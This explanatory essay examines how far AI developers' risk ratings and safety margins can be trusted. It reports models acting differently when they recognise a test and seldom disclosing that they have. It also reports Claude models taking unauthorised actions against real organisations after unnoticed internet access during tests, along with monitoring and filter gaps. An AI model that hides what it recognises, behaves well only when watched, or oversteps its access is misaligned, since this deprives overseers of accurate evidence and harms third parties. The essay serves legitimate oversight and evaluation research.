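Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best.

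Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly. A margin is affected by whether models think about this unprompted and change their behaviour as a result, which the study did not measure. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether behaviour changes, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

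A developer who relied on the 7% figure would expect only about a fifth of the cheating that occurs without that line. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is still worrying that the newer model looks much safer than its predecessor partly because it responds more to being told about the test.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and found that awareness of being tested seemed to affect a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not report how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

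Without that information, nobody can calculate the correction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, and never in the 43% where awareness of the test affected a choice. If those situations were otherwise typical, the rate without awareness would be about 1.8%, a modest change. But a model may be most likely to recognise a test when the temptation is unusually strong, and it could otherwise do the most harm in those situations.

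Testers can't rely on a model's output to show that it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says its argument about misalignment is limited by the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

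One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. In preliminary work described in *rephrasing reduces eval awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally failed to recognise mathematics questions as tests after they were rewritten. Researchers can also suppress the internal signals associated with a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which this increased misaligned behaviour, as expected if awareness had been making the model look safer. However, the intervention may have altered something else in the model, so the cause is uncertain.

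Both remedies work better for ordinary tasks than for catastrophic ones. A tester can disguise a mathematics question, but it is hard to fake a realistic chance to seize control of a power grid, and far too dangerous to offer a real one.

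## How have recent estimates of AI capability and risk held up?

AI developers' ratings of catastrophic risk are almost impossible to score so far, but people can check some of the claims they rest on, and several of Anthropic's were wrong. Its biological-weapons filters had been off for part of its traffic for eleven months, and for a long time it did not notice that its models could reach the internet during tests. METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's ratings, agreed with the ratings but often disagreed with the reasons for them. Forecasts of AI's abilities have more often been too low than too high, though some well-known forecasts gave dates that were too early.

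### What can be scored

A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence for a rating of "very low". Suppose a developer uses those words to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, and a critic puts the chance at 1 in 20. A year without a catastrophe then has a 99.9% chance by the developer's estimate and a 95% chance by the critic's. After one such year, someone who started out thinking the two were equally likely to be right should be about 51% sure of the developer's figure. The evidence would favour that figure by 20 to 1 only after about 60 such years, far longer than any AI model stays in use.

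Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Her criticism applies more to the overall risk ratings than to some of the claims that support them, which are specific enough to check. A developer that relies on a filter is claiming that the filter is switched on, and one that relies on monitoring is claiming that somebody would notice a problem. If such a claim is false, the rating deserves less confidence, though it may still be right because other safeguards may have been enough.

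### Anthropic's ratings since 2025

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models in four rounds.

| Published | Main models | Anthropic's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

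The first of these assessments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for ones that the company's safety policy might later require. It described the risk as of early summer, relied largely on evidence up to August 20 and came out at the end of October. By the time outsiders can read a rating, the company may already be using a more capable model.

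In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

It also described two situations that people can compare with later events. Serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything the models did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did such work with very little oversight. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Anthropic has clearly moved away from the first situation but has no scale for measuring how close it is to the second.

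Alongside its April rating, Anthropic warned in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. Four months later it raised the rating to "low", citing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's case for a very low risk depends on its checks, and the incidents were new evidence about how well those checks worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), however, presents the higher rating as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

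Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 review a draft of the August assessment and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The model called the assessment candid and largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It reported that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating, and objected that Anthropic had redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative about alignment. The model pointed out that, as a Claude model, it is not an independent judge of Claude models, but Anthropic published its criticisms and called them fair.

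All the changes in the table are upward. The risk may have grown, because each rating covers more capable models than the last. If the ratings were all of the same system, the upward changes would suggest that the early ratings were biased, because revisions to an unbiased estimate should average out to zero.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons. In August, it said its models do not meet the new threshold but may give relevant attackers significant help, so they might well have met the old one.

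The new wording may be better, but it makes the margins in the two reports impossible to compare. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AI companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax their rules, but wants them to have much stronger reasons when a model is about to break those rules.

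### The filter gap

Anthropic has revised one rating for a period it had already assessed. The February rating for known biological weapons relied partly on classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous help. Anthropic has released models with these classifiers since May 2025, but until April 2026 it did not run them on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

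A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic could have found a problem in this traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts. The chance of noticing a harmful exchange was therefore close to zero, so the lack of reported misuse was no evidence of safety.

The February report listed the classifiers among the protections against known weapons, along with "manual vetting" of users exempt from the classifiers. The contractors were exempt in practice, and outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic now says the report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk.

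Better measurements of the classifiers would not have revealed this mistake. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it sees, but 10% of dangerous requests arrive through a channel it does not cover. About 11% of dangerous requests then get through instead of 1%. Testing the classifier on more examples would not correct this elevenfold error in the safety margin.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had written during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the 378, chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

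This is reassuring, but how much depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises misuse. If it recognises half of all harmful conversations, there could have been four harmful ones, with a 6% chance that it missed them all. If it recognises only one in ten, there could have been 28, with about a 5% chance that it missed them all. The sample of 30 is also small, so even if all 30 were innocent, about 35 of the 378 could have been concerning.

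Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". That seems right even if nobody was harmed, because a rating should reflect what could have happened. Anthropic also concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely.

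A second failure involved some of the same vendors. After an outsider alerted it in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, this access included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then it had lasted several weeks.

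### Tests with unnoticed internet access

Some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests went wrong in a similar way. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

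Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

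The wider search is much better evidence than the first one, but it was tested on only four incidents. It found all four, which at 95% confidence is still compatible with a method that catches only about half of such incidents. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than others.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The following month, Anthropic rated that model's sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" without knowing about the incident. The incident was far from catastrophic, so it does not refute the rating. But Anthropic's argument for the rating depends partly on its monitoring being able to catch a seriously misaligned model. Mowshowitz points out that the company discovered the internet access only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI, and asks whether it would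 notice such a model.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration mistake rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models but had not expected these consequences.

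Anthropic's first search found roughly one incident per 47,000 transcripts, but the UK AI Security Institute found a much higher rate of bad behaviour when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. The two figures cover different models and count different things, so the ratio between them is not a like-for-like comparison. Still, using the lower figure to predict the institute's result would have underestimated it by a factor of about 10,000.

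### METR's reviews

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions since the first report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) accepted the rating for Opus 4.6 but considered several supporting claims weak. Its main objection was that the model's ability to recognise tests might undermine the assessment of its alignment.

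The March reviewers relied partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. They could not have known that an early version had broken into a real system during a test in January. Their statement about public use was still accurate, but the break-in shows how little the absence of known incidents can prove.

The May review is the most instructive because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with its argument. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. It had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR (2026) concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer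 as a "no".

METR had reason to distrust such surveys. In a trial it ran in 2025, AI made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. The reviewers also criticised the logic of Anthropic's argument, because AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all the research itself.

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of Opus 4.6 because of what people had learned since the model's release. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in any important field, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. Anthropic's estimate therefore held up, but it adds only limited support to a track record, because getting the right answer once with a poor method is no particular reason to expect the method to work again.

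In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Mowshowitz summarises the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

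METR had much more access for its next two publications, on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk. But it finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic had thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate such research, so the margin had shrunk substantially, and possibly disappeared, within five months.

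Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Five reviews that mostly agree with Anthropic are some reassurance, although they all come from one organisation, which has worked under Anthropic's redaction rules and sometimes relied on the same incomplete records as the company.

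### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to score because their outcomes become known. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

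The institute also scored three questions about AI benchmarks. Across all four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The same forecasters overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

These errors look more like bias than pure overconfidence. An overconfident but unbiased forecaster would be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, but nearly all the surprises on AI were in the same direction. The four questions also depended on the same general advance in AI, so the errors are closer to one mistake than to four. The forecasters were probably overconfident as well, since anyone who had allowed for a shared error would have given the gold medal more than a 2.3% chance.

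The institute found that participants who were very worried about human extinction had predicted near-term events about as accurately as those who were not, so a good record of forecasting AI's abilities may not show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust.

In another of the institute's studies, specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. They thought the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. A developer relying on their forecasts would have expected to have at least five years to prepare, but would have had almost no time.

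Simple extrapolation has also underestimated AI progress. METR measures this progress by "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 it found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate they would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in nine months, but METR (2026) estimates that they grew by a factor of about six, doubling every three and a half months. In the original study, METR had also noticed a faster recent trend, with time horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate they would have grown by a factor of 4.8, which is much closer to METR's later estimate.

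One of the main researchers behind the measure warns that people overstate its precision. People also often misread it as the length of time an AI can work on its own. The problem had become worse by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that these skills are becoming more difficult to measure.

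Anthropic's Model 2 is an example of how hard it is to estimate AI capability. On the company's general index of ability, it scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also scored lower on this test than the older Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8%.

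Scores can also rise too quickly for a buffer to be useful. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version of the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The best standard score had risen by an average of about 10 points a month. At that rate, a 20-point buffer based on the March scores would have lasted about two months, even without a better setup.

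### Forecasts that were too early

Some forecasts have instead overestimated AI. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later. Machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time programmers spent on each task in METR's 2025 trial by 38%, but it increased the time by 19%. The trial involved only 16 programmers, working on projects they knew well with early-2025 tools, so it is poor evidence about current models. But it shows that experts can overestimate AI's practical value while underestimating its test scores.

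The best-known early forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by the middle of that year. The best ordinary score was about 75% that summer and had reached only about 81% by the end of the year. In December 2025, the group released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had.

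The group then changed direction. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

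These revisions are new forecasts rather than outcomes, so they cannot show that the earlier dates were wrong. Sentinel's single move to an earlier date could reflect bias but does not prove it. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier, which does not suggest a steady bias. Such large swings could mean that the group was overconfident each time, but it has always given wide ranges, and both sets of dates may fall inside them. The two groups were also responding to much of the same news in 2026, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the new forecasts are right, people will be able to score them by about 2028.

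## What makes a stated margin more trustworthy, and when is it better to state none?

A developer should state a number when other people can use it to compare risks, find a disagreement or catch a mistake. It is better to state none when the number would be the main reason for releasing a system and nobody could show it was wrong. Several corrections can make stated margins more trustworthy, but the evidence that they work comes almost entirely from quantities whose true values people eventually learn.

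### The case for numbers

Anyone who releases a dangerous system accepts some risk, whether or not they write it down. The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI says that people in mature industries tell decision-makers how large a risk would be if nobody acted, what they propose to do about it, and how much "residual risk" would remain. The engineer roughly estimates that the highest risk oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk, and wants these companies to say what risk they are accepting and why they are so sure.

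This is a strong argument, because a company that calls a risk acceptable must have some idea of how large it is. As with Anthropic's verbal ratings, a regulator could agree with the word "acceptable" but have a very different level of risk in mind.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues more broadly that numbers let analysts compare AI risks with older ones, see which uncertainties matter most and revise their estimates as evidence arrives. Building a risk model helps even before there is a final figure, because people have to write down their assumptions and often notice where they lack evidence.

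Even inaccurate figures can be useful. Suppose one risk model predicts $10 million of damage a year and another predicts $1 billion, but in both, better monitoring prevents more damage than stricter checks on users. A developer could reasonably start with monitoring without knowing which total is right. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. The agreement is less reassuring if both models rely on assumptions from the same source.

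The MIRI engineer's own figures show how hard it is to produce a good estimate. The engineer uses 5–10%, the median from a 2023 survey of AI experts, as the chance that AI causes human extinction, and guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would make that chance 10 to 100 times smaller. Readers can see and dispute these estimates, but they can't check whether they are right.

### The case against

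A number can persuade people who are unable to judge it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, argued against relying on safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). On a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) described meeting a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because the companies' systems had become too complex for regulators to understand. When she asked how regulators could know whether the results were even reasonable, he had no answer. Graydon and Holloway repeat a similar warning, that apparent rigour may lead decision-makers to trust "superficially plausible nonsense".

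Adding detail to a risk model can make the stated margin less trustworthy. A model with five factors has ten pairs of factors that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Most analysts assume that all the factors are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data could support very detailed risk models. They also pointed out that analysts can cover only some of the possible scenarios, so many estimates are lower bounds on the risk, while a safety margin needs an upper bound.

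People who have to meet a target can also adjust their numbers without obviously cheating. Suppose a developer estimates risk by multiplying ten factors and gets nine times the permitted level. If its analysts lower every factor by 20%, the estimate falls by a factor of about 9.3 and meets the target. A reviewer would find it hard to object to any one change, because experts' honest estimates of a single factor often differ by much more than 20%.

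When inspectors find a fault at an American nuclear plant, the operator and the regulator each calculate how much it raises the risk of damage to the reactor core. Devanney, a blogger who strongly opposes such calculations, describes five serious faults for which the two results differed by more than a factor of ten. In one case the regulator's figure was 800 times the operator's. We can't tell from five cases how common such gaps are or whether any operator adjusted its numbers, but operators have an obvious interest in low estimates.

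Another objection is that working on the safety argument distracts people from the design. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safer. Haddon-Cave (2017) traced the loss of the Nimrod aircraft to seven factors over three decades, starting with poor design and modifications that created a way for fuel to reach pipes at 400 degrees. Changing the design would have helped far more than estimating the risk more precisely.

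Defenders of safety cases have reasonable replies. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge offshore companies' safety cases so rigorously. He found no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates with safety cases. He also cites a 2003 review that found good support for the view that the British rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Wilkinson worked on those rules, so he is not neutral. Rigorous challenge may also not be enough. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

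Fixed rules have weaknesses too. According to Graydon and Holloway, a British committee in the 1970s found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and were often out of date before or shortly after they took effect. Outdated rules would be a worse problem for AI, which changes much faster than factories did.

Neither side has much evidence about accidents. Leveson notes that civil aviation relies on prescriptive rules and has an excellent safety record, but aviation has many other advantages. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost, so safety cases are not unusual in lacking this evidence.

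### When to leave the number out

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) take a middle position. They use probabilities only after judging an argument sound, mainly to decide how much effort to put into less critical systems and to assess the remaining doubts.

For some extreme risks, an argument from the system's design is better than any probability. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of people fearing that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. Engineers can reply that the core does not contain enough fissile material, which is much more convincing than calculating that a core with enough material would probably not explode. An AI developer could similarly argue that a model with no internet connection cannot attack a power station over the internet. But somebody has to check that the connection is absent, and Anthropic's testers were wrong for months about whether it was.

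Jackson and colleagues stress that the same estimate can be good enough for one decision but not for another. The table applies this point to some decisions AI developers face.

| Decision | What a number has to show | What to do without a good number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which safeguard to improve first | Which weakness adds the most risk | Rank the weaknesses and give reasons |
| Whether to investigate a danger | That the risk might exceed the limit | Investigate if the harm would be severe |
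| How widely to release a system whose errors people can correct | An upper limit on the error rate | Start with few users and check every result |
| Whether to release a system that could cause a catastrophe | An upper limit well below the acceptable risk, even if the argument is flawed | Remove the dangerous ability or access, or delay the release |

A developer could abuse this advice by declaring every awkward risk impossible to quantify. The remedy is to treat a missing estimate as an unknown margin, which does not count in favour of release. The developer should also state what it does not know and what evidence would change its decision.

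### Widening experts' ranges

One way to correct for overconfidence is to measure how badly experts have missed in the past and widen their new ranges to match. The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter did this in 1994, using past data to estimate an "inflation factor" that he applied equally to all experts. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) presents a version that corrects each expert separately, shifts the best guess, and stretches the lower and upper parts of the range by different amounts.

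They tested their method on a study by Cooke in which seven experts estimated how many trackable objects had gone into orbit in each of 26 years. One expert's 90% ranges missed the true number 18 times, when a well-calibrated expert would have missed two or three times. This expert's best guesses were also typically about two and a half times too high. For the following year, the expert gave a range of 572 to 865 objects and a best guess of 712. Their method changed the range to 2 to 1,490 and the best guess to 335.

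The corrected range is about five times as wide as the original and has a different centre. Widening the range alone would have left it centred on a number that was probably much too high. For a new expert in the same field with no track record, the method turns a range of 400 to 500 into one of 38 to 1,202.

Clemen and Lichtendahl show that the correction is feasible, but they do not report whether the corrected ranges contained the true values for new questions. The correction also needs a lot of data. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth for 10 of 20 past questions. With so few questions, the expert's long-run hit rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges then need to be widened by a factor of between 1.5 and 4.7. A stated margin of 4 standard deviations could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 down to 0.8, and the failure probability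 could be anywhere from about 4 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised a different objection in 1971. If experts suspect the analyst is adjusting their answers, they may change what they say to compensate, and the analyst then has to adjust again. Savage called this an "escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, although they believe most experts would want to be calibrated.

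For AI catastrophes, analysts would have to take the factor from other questions, such as forecasts of test scores. That factor might be wrong, but most experts' ranges are too narrow, so applying it is probably better than leaving the ranges unchanged.

### Predicting results before a test

Developers can collect the data for such a correction by publishing predictions before each test. For example, a developer could give a 90% range for a new model's score on a hacking test, or for the share of planted misuse that its reviewers will catch.

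A common scoring rule for 90% ranges penalises both width and misses, so uselessly wide ranges do badly:

score = width of the range + 20 × the distance by which the result falls outside it

Lower scores are better. Suppose one developer predicts a test score of 40 to 60 and another predicts 30 to 70. If the result is 55, they score 20 and 40, so the first developer does better. If the result is 65, it falls 5 points outside the first developer's range, so that developer scores 20 + (20 × 5), or 120, while the second still scores 40. In the long run, forecasters do best under this rule by giving ranges that match what they believe.

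Ten predictions are often enough to expose serious overconfidence. If a developer's 90% ranges contain the result only half the time, there is about an 83% chance that at most six of ten independent ranges will contain it. A well-calibrated developer would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Distinguishing a true success rate of 80% from one of 90% takes about a hundred predictions. Developers would also have to publish all their predictions in advance, or they could reveal only the successful ones.

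This correction has better evidence than most. In the geopolitical tournament that Moore and colleagues analysed, volunteers who made forecasts and learned the outcomes were overconfident by only a few percentage points. But the events they forecast were not rare, and a developer that predicts test scores well may still be wrong about which score is dangerous.

Experiments can test some of those further steps. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing risk models with trials in which novice hackers attempt a task with unrestricted access to an AI model. If analysts assumed that access would raise novices' success rate from 10% to 15%, and a large trial finds that it rises to 30%, the success rate they assumed was half the measured one. Analysts can also vary each factor to see where a mistake would change the final estimate most. Neither method can show that the complete estimate is right,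 and the trial would not measure how many people will attempt an attack.

### Loosening limits as a record grows

Regulators often want proof that a critical system is safe before anyone uses it, but the most convincing evidence comes from use. *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023) discusses this problem for new systems that need extremely high reliability. One solution is to start with limited use and allow more as the system's safety record grows.

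Strigini (2025) adds that a fallback, such as a separate safety device, can limit the risk at the start. If engineers are 99% confident that a system causes an accident at most once in 100,000 uses, the worst-case risk on the first use is about 1 in 100. If the fallback ensures that even a faulty system causes an accident at most once in 1,000 uses, that risk falls to about 1 in 50,000. After about 1,000 uses without an accident, the record itself makes accident rates above 1 in 1,000 unlikely, so the fallback no longer improves the estimate.

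Utah is using a similar approach for medical AI. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Oversight loosens in stages, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The table shows what the rule of three would give if physicians found no errors.

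| Patients | What physicians do | Upper limit on the error rate at the end of the stage (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | Approve every prescription | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Review decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Check a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

If physicians checked 20 random cases a week in the last stage and found no errors for a year, the limit would fall to about 0.2%. All these limits would double if physicians noticed only half of the errors. The limits also cover only mistakes a physician can recognise when reviewing the case, so they exclude a bad reaction that appears weeks later.

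The scheme suits this use because mistakes are likely to be minor. After 100 patients without an error, the true error rate could still be 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before a physician reviewed it. That may be tolerable because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but it would not be for a drug that could kill someone on the first dose.

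Staging fails for harms that must never happen even once. If a system has worked n times without a catastrophe, its failure probability could still be about 3 ÷ n per use, and at that rate the chance of a catastrophe in the next n uses is about 95%. A clean record therefore can't justify even doubling the system's use. Limiting the number of users doesn't solve the problem either, because one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

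Developers can expand a model's access in stages, instead of its number of users, for example by letting it propose changes to a computer system before letting it make them. Early failures are then small enough to survive and learn from. This works only if smaller failures come before serious ones, which would not happen with a model that behaves well until it has more access.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone detects it, and whether it is possible to recover. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo the harm already done. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't withdraw the model.

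### Auditors and insurers

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Some audits may start much earlier. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may not know at first what to check against.

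Auditors with enough access can check many of the facts a safety margin depends on, such as whether a filter is switched on, whether logs exist and whether published test scores match the company's records. An auditor might have found the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters by comparing a list of all the places where people use a model with a list of those its filters cover. But that gap lasted eleven months and could have opened and closed between two annual audits. Developers also replace models within months, so an annual audit may miss some models entirely.

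Without outcome data, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own procedure for estimating a 1 in a million risk, but not that the risk is really 1 in a million. Readers could easily mistake the first confirmation for the second.

Good audits also need enough qualified people. In 2014, Leveson counted about 100 staff in Norway who regulated 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Auditors need to be independent as well. Workshop participants said that an organisation should not audit a developer it has provided services to, and Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random.

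Insurance would give someone outside the company a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Comparing several insurers' answers would show where they disagree. But if officials specify the disaster, insurers estimate only how much it would cost, and someone still has to estimate how likely it is. Gabriel Weil, in the same magazine, wants to make liability insurance mandatory instead of letting developers choose their own auditors, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments.

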